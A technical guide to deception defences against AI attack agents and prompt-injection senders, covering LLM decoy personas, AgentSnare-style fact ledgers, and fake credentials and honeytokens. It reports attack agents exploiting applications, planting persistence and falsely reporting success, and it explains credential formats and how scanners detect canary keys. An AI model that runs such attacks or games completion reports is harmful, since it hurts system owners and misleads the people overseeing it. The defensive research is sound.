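| Tone | The production agent's usual reply length, formatting and form of address | The attacker may already have seen several real replies |
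| Permissions | Can read files but cannot change them or run programs | Gives a believable reason for refusing some requests |
| What it gives up easily | Folder names, file names and ordinary settings | Lets the attacker make progress |
| What it withholds | Passwords, until the sender asks for a specific file | An assistant that volunteers passwords looks suspicious |
| How it fails | The production agent's error messages and rate limits | An unfamiliar error marks the point of the switch |

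Read-only access also simplifies the ledger, because the attacker cannot create or delete anything that later replies would have to reflect. Jin's scripted decoy follows the advice on failures by copying the production service's errors and rate limits. MIRAGE's fixed "Processing..." reply shows how easily a builder can overlook such failures.

What the persona reveals can depend on the attacker's behaviour. *AgentTrap* starts with limited false responses and offers stronger signs of a weakness only if the agent keeps probing with more targeted requests. This suits a chat persona because a sender who asks one odd question and moves on receives very little false information.

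The instructions also have to keep the model's reasoning out of its replies. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues found that some reasoning models printed lines such as "The user wants to..." in their simulated terminal output. One of them, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, passed about 97% of automatic plausibility checks when tested alone but only 57% inside the honeypot, where ordinary code had already handled the easier commands. A stricter prompt, an output filter and fixed answers for a few awkward commands raised the pass rate to about 100% on a set of thirteen commands. The checks caught only obvious faults, but the drop from 97% to 57% is a good reason to test a model inside the finished decoy.

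### Taking over in mid-conversation

A persona that takes over partway through a session inherits the voice and claims of the earlier answers. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one model writes the early answers and another writes the last. They paired nine models in every combination and ran 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks. About a quarter of the switches changed the score significantly. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on questions about a passage, but it changed the success rate by as much as 11 percentage points when the task was to follow a growing list of formatting rules, so using a model from the same family does not guarantee a smooth switch.

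The scores measure correctness, not whether a reader would notice the change. But Khraishi and colleagues also observed that the new model sometimes treated earlier answers as settled and stayed consistent with them, even when it could check the original passage. This tendency helps a decoy.

A small decoy model may need the whole conversation to take over well. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched coding tasks from a stronger model to a weaker one partway through. With the full record of the stronger model's work, the weaker Claude model made up 50% of the difference in success rate between the two, and the weaker GPT model made up 79%. With only the edited files, the figures fell to 28% and 53%. A chat is much simpler than a coding task, but the result suggests giving the decoy the earlier conversation. The decoy should receive only the messages that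 the sender has seen, because the production agent's hidden instructions and tool results may contain real data.

Jin's trained decoy comes from the same family as his production model and uses the same chat template, the format for presenting a conversation to a model. Another language model judged that the two models' answers agreed on 92.9% of harmless requests. A scripted decoy that added a fake credential to every reply agreed with the production model on only 7.6%. Its agreement rose to 88.9% when Jin restricted the credentials to suspicious requests and phrased them in the model's usual voice. But most harmless requests would not trigger a credential, so the improvement shows little about how natural the credentials sound when they do appear.

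Khraishi and colleagues suggest giving the new model a short handoff instruction, though they did not test one. For a decoy persona, the instruction could be to continue as the same assistant, treat its earlier answers as true, and avoid greeting the sender again. The builder should also copy the production agent's claims into the ledger before the decoy's first reply. If the production agent has said it cannot open files, the persona would contradict itself by listing a directory two messages later. It would have to keep to that limit and offer something else, such as an invented account of how the billing system works.

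### AgentSnare's ledger

AgentSnare puts a decoy beside a web application. It adds hints about a maintenance login to the application's pages and response headers, and an attack agent that follows them reaches a simulated computer. Requests to the real application go through as usual. The decoy handles each command in the following steps.

1. Ordinary code, which the paper calls the virtual kernel, checks whether the command concerns something that already exists in the ledger. If it does, the code answers directly. The ledger contains objects such as files and accounts, their properties, the relations between them and any changes the attacker has made.
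2. If the command reaches into a part of the computer that does not exist yet, AgentSnare consults a graph of possible discoveries. Its nodes are items such as files, credentials and services, with links such as "references" or "authenticates to" between them. Only items connected to the current command may appear next. Opening a settings file called .env, for example, may reveal a database password but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.
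3. A language model proposes a reply together with the facts needed to support it.
4. The code runs three checks on the proposal. The meaning check asks whether the reply fits the command, has the right format and contains only what that command could reveal. The state check asks whether the new facts agree with the ledger, stay within the limits set by the graph and can be reproduced later. The safety check looks for real secrets and for violations of basic system rules, such as file permissions.
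5. If the proposal passes, the code commits the new facts to the ledger and extends the graph. If it fails, both stay as they were, and the attacker gets an error that introduces no new fact.
6. The code assembles the final output. It takes fixed values such as user names and permissions from the ledger, and free text such as log entries from the model.

In the paper's notation, the proposal in step 3 is

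(õ, ΔW) = M(h, a, W, F, q)

where M is the model, h the history inside the decoy, a the current command, W the ledger, F the set of items the graph allows next, and q a description of the protected server. The output has two parts, the proposed reply õ and the new facts ΔW.

Separating the facts from the reply lets the code check and reuse them. If a configuration file names a database server, the ledger gains entries for both the file and the server, so the server is there when the attacker looks for it. This can fail if the model puts a name in the reply but leaves it out of the list of facts. A builder could guard against this by having code search the reply for host names, paths and accounts, and reject any that are missing from the list.

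Answering repeat questions with code also saves money. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues divided the work the same way in their SSH honeypot, using built-in commands and a store of earlier answers. Together with shorter prompts and histories, this cut the average session from about 13,100 tokens to 4,900 and from ten model calls to four.

### Training a small model to propose facts

AgentSnare uses Qwen3-4B to write the proposals, although a large commercial model could also do this. Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a single graphics card. The researchers trained it on simulated attacks in which one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the attacker and another, the teacher, wrote the decoy's replies.

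For each attacker command, the teacher wrote three candidate replies, and the code discarded any that failed the checks. For each remaining candidate, the simulation sampled four next moves by the attacker. It kept the candidate that most often led the attacker to continue exploring the decoy. Four samples allow only five possible scores, so ties must have been common. The simulation broke ties by first favouring replies that led the attacker to examine the new content, then those that less often made the attacker suspicious, made it stop or sent it back to the real target. The chosen reply was added to the history, and the process repeated for up to 100 rounds.

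The researchers kept 503 simulated attacks with 24,807 chosen replies, after removing those with contradictions or telltale phrases such as "as an AI". They trained Qwen3-4B to produce the chosen reply from the same information the teacher received. The training data contained nothing from the later test, and none of the test's attackers used DeepSeek. The small model still learned what holds the attention of one simulated attacker, and a human might react differently.

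### Results against attack agents

AgentSnare's main test used 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of applications with real, known vulnerabilities. The attack program PentestGPT ran against each application with four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3), for 60 pairings of model and application. Each pairing had three attempts of up to 200 tool calls and counted as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

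The comparison included two other interactive honeypots behind the same maintenance login: Cowrie, a widely used simulated shell with scripted responses, and HoneyLLMd, which generates its responses with a language model. Another condition used 13 fixed traps of the kinds found in CHeaT and Mantis, such as false vulnerability reports.

| Defence | Tool calls absorbed by the decoy | Later actions kept in the decoy after first entry | Completion reports based on decoy evidence | Pairings in which the real target was exploited |
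|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 85 of 294 (28.9%) | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 369 of 517 (71.4%) | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 648 of 724 (89.5%) | 0 of 60 |

The attackers failed in 31 pairings even without a defence, and AgentSnare prevented all 29 attacks that had otherwise succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29. In their completion reports, agents repeatedly claimed to have finished the job and offered invented material as proof, which suggests how the decoy worked. Part of the benefit may come from using up half of the 200 calls, and the paper includes no test of how often the agents would succeed with 100 calls and no decoy.

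The fixed traps, by contrast, influenced fewer than 20% of the agents' steps on average. Eight of the 13 caused no visible action, and the other five each took up one or two of the agent's calls. One trap claimed that the server had a user called LLM with a weak password. The agent checked the list of users, found no such account and returned to its attack. Similar traps had stopped every agent in CHeaT's own tests a year earlier. The new test adapted them to web pages and used stronger models, so the results are not directly comparable, but a false claim clearly works poorly as a trap if an agent can disprove it with one command.

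AgentSnare's main results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the ledger. A smaller test with another attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, gives a better indication. This attacker exploited six of the 15 applications without a defence, four when GPT-6 Luna wrote the replies turn by turn, and one when GPT-6 Luna worked with AgentSnare's ledger and code. The ledger also kept 5.6 percentage points more of the later actions in the decoy. Against the full system, which uses the trained small model, the attacker exploited none. These results suggest that the ledger helps, but chance could easily explain the difference between four applications and one.

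When Rouxii, the attack agent that looks for signs of a honeypot, ran on GPT-5.4, AgentSnare still absorbed 39.6% of its calls. Rouxii exploited no real targets, compared with three when there was no defence. Decoy evidence was the basis for 77.6% of its completion reports, down from 96.5% for GPT-5.4 without the honeypot checks. Rouxii was therefore more careful about what it accepted as proof, but it spent just as much of its time in the decoy.

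AgentTrap, which also bases each reply on earlier ones and on the real application's behaviour, had much less success. Attackers still reached the real target in 38 of 48 runs, compared with 46 without a defence. Five of the eight prevented attacks involved two agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded every time in two of the three agents that used them. The real application's vulnerability was easy to exploit in this test, as the 46 successes without a defence show, and a consistent story does little to stop an agent that can quickly reach its target.

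### Using the ledger in a chat persona

AgentSnare's percentages do not predict how a chat persona would perform. Its attackers could switch between the real application and the decoy at any time, whereas an attacker in a diverted chat session can reach only the decoy. AgentSnare's attackers also reached the decoy on their own, while a chat persona receives only the sessions that a detector flags.

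The method carries over to a chat persona more easily than the numbers do. The persona can store its facts in a ledger, limit what each answer may reveal and check new facts before sending them. Recognising a repeat question is harder, because a shell command has a fixed form but a sender can ask for the same password in many ways. One solution is to have a model translate each message into a simple request, such as "read file" with a path. Code can then look up the answer in the ledger, and the model can put it into the persona's words. Translation errors would still cause contradictions, so this step needs its own tests.

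The following invented example uses the freight company's finance assistant. The production agent mentions no files before the diversion, and the ledger starts with a server, a folder and read-only access.

In the first turn, the sender asks what is in the billing folder. The model proposes two files, a subfolder, and a last-modified date for one of the files. None of these facts conflict with the ledger, so the code commits them and the persona lists the contents.

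Next, the sender asks for config.yaml. The model proposes the database settings and an administrator's login key for another server. The graph links this file only to the billing database, so the proposal fails the state check. AgentSnare would return an error here, but a chat persona usually has time for another attempt. The second proposal contains only the database settings, with a password that a separate program generates. A comment dated April would also have failed, because the ledger dates the file's last change to 3 March.

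In the third turn, the sender asks what is in "the database". The ledger lists only one database, billing_prod, so the code uses that one. The model proposes three tables, and the persona names them.

Each row in the table below adds to the facts above it.

| Point in the session | Facts added to the ledger | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| At diversion | Server fin-files-01; folder /srv/billing; the assistant can only read | Contents of the folder |
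| After turn 1 | README.md; config.yaml, last changed 3 March 2026; subfolder exports | Text of either file; contents of exports |
| After turn 2 | config.yaml names server billing-db-02, database billing_prod, account billing_ro and its password | Tables in billing_prod |
| After turn 3 | billing_prod contains invoices, customers and payments | Columns and rows of those tables |

If the sender later asks which server the database was on, the code copies "billing-db-02" from the ledger, whereas a model working from a shortened history might answer "billing-db-01". If the sender asks the assistant to delete config.yaml, the assistant replies that it has read-only access, and the file still appears in the next file listing.

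### One attacker, several sessions

An attacker who returns the next day will expect the same files. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose a separate ledger for each attacker, covering files, running programs, network services, credentials, logs, and invented names and projects. To recognise a returning attacker, their system would score each stored ledger using clues in the new session. Reuse of a planted password would count for more than a shared network address. The system would reopen a ledger only if its score passed a threshold and clearly exceeded the next-highest score. Until then, the visitor would see only items that did not conflict with any of the likely ledgers. The researchers have specified this part but not yet connected it to their honeypot. An assistant that requires a login can identify returning attackers by their accounts instead.

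If the persona keeps a separate ledger for each account, an attacker who controls two accounts can expose the decoy by getting different file lists for the same server. The basic story, such as server names and folders, should therefore be the same for everyone, with only later changes stored separately for each account.

Using a different password in each session helps the defender trace where a leak came from, but two versions of the same shared file should contain the same password. The persona could instead offer access tokens issued to individual users, which would naturally differ between accounts.

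## Making fake credentials

An attacker can test a stolen password or key offline, by examining its form in the decoy's reply, or online, by trying it on the service it is supposed to open. The offline check takes almost no effort, and the defender never sees it. The online check immediately exposes a purely invented key, but it can also alert the defender, who then learns where the attacker is and what they want. A few lines of code can generate fakes that pass most offline checks. For a fake to pass an online check, the defender needs a real account on the service or a copy of the service.

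### Checking the form offline

Many services issue keys that a program can check without contacting the service. In 2021, GitHub, which hosts software projects, redesigned its access tokens so that secret scanners, programs that search files for leaked keys, would raise fewer false alarms. A personal access token now consists of the prefix "ghp_", 30 random characters and a six-character checksum calculated from those random characters. According to its source code, the secret scanner KeyHog checks a token by applying a standard formula called CRC32 to the 30 random characters, which gives a 32-bit number. KeyHog then writes the number in Base62, a notation that uses digits and both uppercase and lowercase letters, and compares the result with the token's last six characters.

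A language model cannot realistically calculate CRC32 while it writes a reply, so the last six characters of a fake token it writes are a guess. Six random Base62 characters are correct about once in 57 billion attempts (62⁶). The odds improve to about one in 4.3 billion (2³²) only if the guess is a random 32-bit number encoded in Base62. More than nine in ten random endings can be recognized as wrong without calculating the checksum, because they encode a number too large for 32 bits. A program can produce the right ending instantly, so a decoy doesn't need to rely on the model's guess. The same code also works for tokens from npm, which distributes JavaScript packages, since GitHub's *Announcing npm’s new access token format* describes the same kind of checksum.

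An access key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has an identifier and a secret. The secret has no known structure to check, but the identifier contains the number of the account that owns the key. Sivakumaran examined more than 3,000 identifiers in *A bitwise analysis of AWS access key identifiers*. Each character is one of 32 and so represents five bits. The first four characters, such as AKIA, give the type of key. The next bit is 1 in keys issued since about 2019, and the 40 bits after it are the account number. Leon (2024)
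gives the example AKIAQYLPMN5HPS2GDVNY in *Research Uncovers AWS Account Numbers Hidden in Access Keys*, which decodes to account 052310077262. Changing only the sixth character from Y to Z gives account 054457560910.

A model that invents two keys for the same company account will therefore almost certainly produce keys from two different accounts. An attacker can discover this offline or by using AWS's *GetAccessKeyInfo* command, which returns the account number for any key identifier. The account number in the keys also has to match any that appears elsewhere in the invented files, such as in the full name of an AWS role.

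The 16 characters after AKIA can only be capital letters and the digits 2 to 7, so if a program picks them at random from all capitals and digits, 85% of its keys will contain a character that no real key uses. Even with the correct set, slightly more than half of the keys would be wrong. Half would have a 0 in the bit that marks newer keys, and nearly all of those would lack other fixed bits that Sivakumaran found in older keys. About 5% more would decode to a 13-digit number, while AWS account numbers have 12 digits. The ledger should therefore store one account number for the invented company, and code should build every identifier from it. An invented number may belong to a stranger's account, which is one reason to use an account that the defender owns.

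JSON Web Tokens, which are signed, contain more information that an attacker can read. They have three parts separated by dots. The first gives the signing method, the second gives details such as the issuer and expiry time, and the third is the signature. The first two parts are JSON text in an encoding that anyone can reverse, and they nearly always begin with "eyJ". An attacker can decode them and see whether the token expired before the file containing it was written, or whether its issuer appears nowhere else in the fabricated material.

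The attacker may also be able to check the signature, depending on the signing method. With HS256, the issuer signs with a secret that outsiders do not have, so they cannot tell a real signature from 32 random bytes encoded as one. With RS256, the issuer usually publishes a key that anyone can use to verify its signatures. Code can sign a token for an invented service with a throwaway private key and publish the matching public key, but it cannot forge a real company's signature. The builder should never sign a decoy with the production service's key, because that would produce a working token.

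Formats also change after a model's training ends. On 27 April 2026, GitHub began moving the installation tokens its apps use to a new format. These tokens used to be exactly 40 characters long and now contain an application number and a signed web token. A model trained on older files will probably keep writing the short version, whereas a developer who generates fake tokens with code can update the format in a few minutes.

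### Letting code write the secret

Language models are a poor source of passwords, even those with no required format, because they keep producing the same ones. For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in early 2026, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The company got only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. If a decoy behaved the same way, two sessions would both produce that password about 13% of the time (0.36²), and an attacker could expose the decoy by comparing the sessions.

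Claude's passwords look strong but are much more predictable than random ones. A random 16-character password drawn from the 70 symbols Irregular counted would have about 98 bits of entropy, meaning 2⁹⁸ equally likely possibilities. Irregular estimated 27 bits for Claude's passwords from the frequency of each character in each position. This estimate treats the positions as independent, so it misses much of the pattern. The 36% chance that a single guess is right is more useful to someone trying to recognise a decoy.

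Other models' passwords followed different patterns. GPT-5.2 began nearly all of its passwords with "v", and Irregular estimated that one of its 20-character passwords had about 20 bits of entropy, equivalent to about a million guesses. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, did not help. At Claude's maximum of 1.0, its most common password still appeared twice in ten attempts.

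The same habits show up in the kinds of files a decoy has to invent. One coding agent wrote an API key, a password for programs, whose last 24 characters alternate between digits and letters. Random characters from the same set would do that about once in 18 million tries. Irregular also searched GitHub for fragments typical of particular models and found dozens of matches, so a password can identify the model that wrote it.

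Real developers also leave model-made passwords in their files, so a single match does not prove that the files are a decoy. But if many people use the same model-made password, it may open someone's real server. A model may also repeat a real secret from its training data.

The safest rule is that the model writes the text around a secret and code fills in the secret itself. Tracebit recommends a similar split in a post on honeypots, with models writing the data, configurations and lures for decoys that ordinary software runs.

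1. The model writes the configuration file with a placeholder, such as {{db_password}}, where the password belongs.
2. Code looks in the ledger for an existing value.
3. If there is none, code creates one in the right format with the operating system's secure random generator, and records the session that received it.
4. Code puts the value into the reply and searches the rest for anything else that looks like a secret, in case the model ignored the instruction.

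When a reply appears word by word, code should replace each placeholder before it is displayed, because an attacker who sees one will know that a program is filling in the file. The model's own copy of the conversation can keep the placeholder, which avoids copying errors in long keys. But without the real value, the model cannot give the first half of the password or spell it backwards, which attackers may request because people use such requests to get past output filters. Code should make these changes, or compare the model's answer with the ledger before sending it.

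Language models are better at generating passwords that a person is supposed to have chosen, which should not look random. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024), Reti, Becker and colleagues tested whether general models could replace the specialised programs that made honeytokens until then. They wrote prompts for seven kinds of fake data, including configuration files, logs and databases, but measured the results only for honeywords (decoy passwords) and robots.txt files, which tell search engines which pages to skip. They combined 16 building blocks into 210 prompts and compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Gemini.

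Reti and colleagues found that an attack designed to pick out the real password succeeded 15.15% of the time against honeywords (fake passwords) written by language models, compared with 29.29% against honeywords made with an earlier method by Juels and Rivest. They also found that the best prompt for one model was not always the best for another. These models are now old, and the task differs from a decoy persona's because honeywords have to hide a real password among them, while a persona usually shows one password with nothing to compare it to. The success rate also measures how closely the fakes resemble human passwords, not whether a model repeats the same password in new conversations. To get realistic passwords without that repetition, a builder can have a model write a few thousand candidates in advance, delete the duplicates and use code to draw one at random.

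### What happens when the attacker tries the key

A fake credential can respond to an online check in four ways.

| Fake credential | What the attacker finds | What the defender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Invented key for an outside service | The service rejects it | Usually nothing |
| Invented password for the defender's own server | The server rejects it | Time and source of the attempt, if the server watches for that password |
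| Live key that grants nothing | The key is valid, but the service refuses every useful request | Time, source and what the attacker wanted |
| Live key to an isolated copy of a service with fake data | The key works | All of this, and what the attacker does next |

An invented key is the easiest to make but gives the defender the least information. If an attacker tries it on an outside service, that service has no reason to report the failed attempt, because the key doesn't belong to any of the defender's accounts. An invented password for the company's own systems can still raise an alarm if the login server keeps a list of such passwords, preferably in scrambled form, and reports any attempt to use one.

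Some real leaked keys are dead, so attackers do not necessarily treat a dead key as a sign of deception. According to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials*, Truffle Security checked 64,024 leaked AWS keys and found that 88% still worked. One dead key should therefore arouse only mild suspicion, but three from the same assistant would be strange. If each had an independent 12% chance of being dead, all three would be dead less than 0.2% of the time.

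A live honeytoken is a real key to an account where it has no permissions. It passes the attacker's first check, which is usually whether the key works. AWS confirms the key's identity, refuses every other request and records them all. The lack of permissions also looks unusual on closer inspection, because 84% of the leaked keys that Truffle Security studied closely had full administrator rights, but by then the attacker has already triggered the alert.

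The alert that someone has used a fake credential depends on the service's records. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains that AWS did not log certain requests, so a thief could use one of Thinkst's honeytokens unnoticed. Thinkst closed the gap by also checking when AWS last recorded each key's use and sending an alert if that date is later than the last entry in the log. The same comparison would help anyone who runs their own honeytokens.

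The fourth option is to make fake credentials that appear to work and give access to a fake environment. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot that imitated a tool server for AI agents, part of AWS's large MadPot network. The intruder took 348 milliseconds to find the tool that handed out fake cloud credentials and tried them within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including mapping the fake storage and accounts, setting up scheduled tasks so that it could return, and trying five ways to take the data. AWS has only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent. If the credentials had not worked, the intruder might have left after ten seconds, and AWS would have learned only that somebody wanted cloud credentials.

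A fake environment takes a lot of work to build, and everything inside it has to match the persona's ledger. A live key without permissions is a sensible default for most decoys. It takes little work to set up, and a builder can add a fake environment later for the keys that attackers use most.

### What thieves did with planted keys

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by hrbrmstr, describes the best-documented case. In 2026, he and a colleague put live AWS honeytokens from Tracebit into fake settings files on their honeypots. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of keys. It disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot. Within ten seconds, it began using the keys to call Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models. It made 19 calls, all to Nova Micro, the cheapest model in its family, and AWS refused every one.

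On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another key and tried the same model ten seconds later. Another thief, interested in spam, first confirmed that the key was real, then sent 34 requests in one second to find out how many emails and text messages the account could send. hrbrmstr counts 52 stolen sets of keys and 25 refused calls. The individual counts add up to more than twice that many calls, so the total of 25 calls is unreliable, but the ten-second delay appears in two separate thefts.

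The choice of target suggests that the main thief wanted to use or resell access to AI models. In October 2026, the security company Sekoia saw a related case on a decoy server running Flowise, a program for building AI agents. An attacker stole the server's credentials and tried to use its AI agent to help attack other targets. A decoy persona also runs on a language model, so some of its visitors may care more about using the model for free than about the invented files.

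These thieves found their keys in files or on exposed servers, not by talking an assistant into giving them up. Prompt-injection attackers probably treat stolen keys in a similar way, because checking keys has become routine. In Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon describes attack agents that tested every stolen key and graded it by what it could reach. Agents like these would detect a dead key immediately and would soon give a low grade to a live key without permissions.

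Fake credentials can be stolen without triggering an alert, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nobody took them. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a test with a decoy tool server between May and July 2026. Of the 24 visitors who exploited it, 19 were looking for credentials, but only three stolen credentials were later seen in use on AWS. Some visitors may have found nothing, and others may have kept their keys for later or recognised them as fake.

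### Giving each session its own key

Giving each session a different key lets the defender trace an alert to one conversation, even if someone uses the key from a different network address than the one used to take it. The spammer in hrbrmstr's case tried the stolen keys from AWS machines that had never visited the honeypots.

Unique keys also have to be random. Nobody will guess the 30 random characters in a GitHub token, so if someone uses the token, they must have got it from the decoy's records or its reply. An alert on a simple password such as "billing2019" is much weaker evidence, because a password-guessing program may have tried it on many servers. Passwords that models often generate will have the same weakness if attackers start adding them to their lists.

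Even a random, unique key identifies only a conversation, not who used the key. It may have been the sender, somebody who read the transcript, or the company's own software. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* warns that secret scanners set off honeytokens by testing whether the keys they find still work, and Thinkst adds a note to alerts that look like this. A company that scans its own chat logs for leaked keys could trigger an alert for every session in which the decoy gave one out, so it should exclude the decoy's logs or register the keys with the scanner's operators.

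Sivakumaran notes that an AWS account can have 5,000 users with two long-term keys each, so a busy decoy that gives every session a new key could reach the limit of 10,000. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* treats temporary keys as practically unlimited. These begin with ASIA instead of AKIA and come with a session token, which the decoy also has to show. An attacker who waits too long will find that the temporary key has expired, so it makes sense to create the live key only when the attacker asks for the file that contains it, as the persona in the earlier finance example does.

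### Keys that attackers recognise

An attacker can recognise some live honeytokens without using them. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, announced this feature for TruffleHog, a widely used secret scanner from Truffle Security. Thinkst offers free honeytokens through canarytokens.org, and the AWS keys among them come from a small number of accounts. TruffleHog decodes the account number in a key, compares it with a list of those accounts and reports any match. It does this without contacting AWS, so the defender gets no alert.

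Other tools have copied the idea. KeyHog has a built-in list of accounts that issue honeytokens, including those of Thinkst's imitators, and skips the live check for keys from those accounts. Users can add accounts to the list. An attacker who has set off one honeytoken can therefore avoid every other key from the same account, and can share the account number with others. hrbrmstr's claim that a thief cannot tell a honeytoken from a real key is true only while the issuing account is not on such a list.

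Detection does more harm to a decoy persona than to an ordinary honeytoken. An attacker who spots a fake key in a persona's reply has good reason to doubt all of the persona's other output, whereas a code repository with a fake key planted in it is otherwise real.

The remedy is to issue keys from an account that nobody associates with deception. Ayrey notes that Thinkst's paid and self-hosted versions are protected against this method. The defender can also open a separate, empty AWS account, use it only for the decoy and replace it once an attacker identifies it. An unfamiliar account number is plausible for a company that already has several AWS accounts. The separate account also limits the damage if someone misconfigures the permissions.

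An attacker's scanner can alert the defender if it tests a planted key from an account it does not list as a source of traps. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes a breach in which an attacker stole secrets from the software company's code repositories and ran TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. Grafana Labs had planted AWS honeytokens from Thinkst's paid service among them. TruffleHog did not recognise the account, so it checked the key with AWS, which set off an alert that showed where the attacker had got in. If the key had come from the free version, TruffleHog would have labelled it as a trap without setting off an alert.

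### Planted keys against ordinary hardening

None of these cases shows whether a fake key prevents a theft that better security would not have prevented. *Optional Traps*, from November 2026, is unusual in testing this directly. Its author, Ghifiardi, built a mock service that stores records and lets anyone with a valid key export them. A debugging page leaks a valid key. In the preliminary run mentioned earlier, an agent used the leaked key to export the records in six requests. It ignored the decoys, which were a fake key in a backup file and a fake internal service.

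The session without decoys went better for the defender. The agent found the key there too, but kept trying the wrong export address until it ran out of time. Each condition had only one session, which is too few to show that decoys help attackers. Ghifiardi treats the result as an accident and used the run only to redesign the defence.

The main experiment tested the debugging page in three setups. The baseline page leaked the real key, and the hardened setup removed the page. In the third setup, the page showed a fake key, and the service blocked any client that used the key, with each block lasting 15 minutes. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters attacked each setup 20 times, with at most eight requests and 90 seconds per attempt. Its instructions said where to look for a key and where to export the records, so the test measured how it used a known weakness rather than whether it could find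 one.

| Version | Real records exported | Attacker blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page shows a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The difference between the baseline and the fake key is clearly not due to chance. If the defence had no effect, all 20 paired attempts would differ in the same direction only about once in 524,000 experiments. But removing the page worked just as well. In the one session without a block, the agent saw the fake key, sent a different, unrecognised key, and then got stuck on a page that did not exist.

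Once the only leak was closed, no attacker succeeded with or without the fake key, so the key had nothing further to prevent. With 20 attempts per version, the true success rate after hardening could still be as high as 16%. Real systems have weaknesses that their owners do not know about, and a fake key might occupy an attacker who would otherwise find one. Testing that would require a service with a second, hidden weakness. The experiment does show that a defender who knows about a leak should close it first, and that the fake key can then alert the defender and identify the client.

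### Blocking after an alert

Ghifiardi also tested the effect of blocking an attacker who has real access as well. On Google's cloud, a scripted attacker received a valid key and used it successfully. The script then logged in to OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program, which sent an alert to the mock service. The service refused the attacker's next export 303 milliseconds after the login began, although the key was still valid. All 100 requests that another client sent during the test succeeded.

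The service accepted alerts only if they had a valid signature and were less than 30 seconds old, and it rejected both a forged alert and a repeated one. These checks are essential because an attacker who can fake an alert can lock out anyone. The 303-millisecond figure comes from a single run, and the attacker was a script that did not try to get around the block.

The last set of trials used groups of agents driven by language models. In one trial, three of five attacking agents used the fake key 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed it to them. The service immediately blocked each one and refused 58 further requests from them, while the other agents kept their access. No agent exported any records, but the block explains little of that result because all 90 attempts went to an address that did not exist. A legitimate agent in the same trial saw the fake key and did not use it, though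 one in an earlier trial had used it and lost its access.

For a decoy persona, blocking matters most when the attacker is signed in. Somebody who has taken over an employee's account may be talking to the decoy while using the real file server. When they try the fake key, the company can suspend the account's access to real systems and leave the decoy session open. The attacker may notice, but by then the defender has more to lose from leaving the real access in place than from ending the deception. Since an honest employee sent to the decoy by mistake might try the same key, the suspension should be short, and a person should read the conversation before anyone extends it.

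## Making fake file listings and database schemas

A fake key usually reaches the attacker inside a file, which the attacker can compare with everything else the decoy has shown. In the tests in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, such comparisons raised doubts. ARTEX, an open-source attack program that criminals and spies used in 2026, distrusted a debugging page that always returned the same secret and reported success even for a closed network port. In another run, ARTEX called a leaked administrator password a decoy because it failed to log in, but then reported a planted key from the same file as genuine.

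ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs. Both attackers had instructions to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts, so a builder should expect a capable agent to check a listing against its files and a schema against its rows.

### What makes a listing believable

*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) includes a good example, a listing of the home folder of a user named elsa. The folder contains a 57 KB command history, a settings file unchanged since 2017, folders left by two JavaScript package managers and a small script, buildcsv.py. The trap is keys.json, which has the same owner as the items around it and an unremarkable size (12 KB) and date (February 2022).

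In one study, 47 people read file listings and other technical material, marking the lines they would exploit and the lines they would avoid as traps. Adding traps made participants about 22% less likely, on average, to find a real weakness. That figure also covers traps in web traffic and server settings, and the participants were marking text rather than attacking a system.

A fake file's name should resemble the other names in its folder. *Making Honey Files Sweeter* (2021) describes ransomware traps in which a program visits folders the user has chosen and gives its fake files names that follow popular conventions. *Honeyfile Camouflage* (Timmer, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a name blends in by turning file names into vectors and calculating the distances between them. One of its two measures uses a simple average, and the other uses clusters, which should suit a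 folder that mixes invoices with scripts. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) scores contents instead, by comparing the words in a fake file with the topics of the files around it.

When a model writes a file listing before the files' contents, the listed sizes can fail to match. *LLMHoney* suggests asking the model for contents when an attacker opens an unknown file, for example 20 lines of log entries. Twenty lines come to about 2 KB, so the attacker will notice if the listing gave the log's size as 48 MB. *LLMHoney*'s test could not reveal this problem because it ran each of its 138 commands in isolation. The simplest remedy is to write the contents first and have code count the bytes. For a large file, the persona can show the first 50 lines and cite a display limit, provided the production agent has one too.

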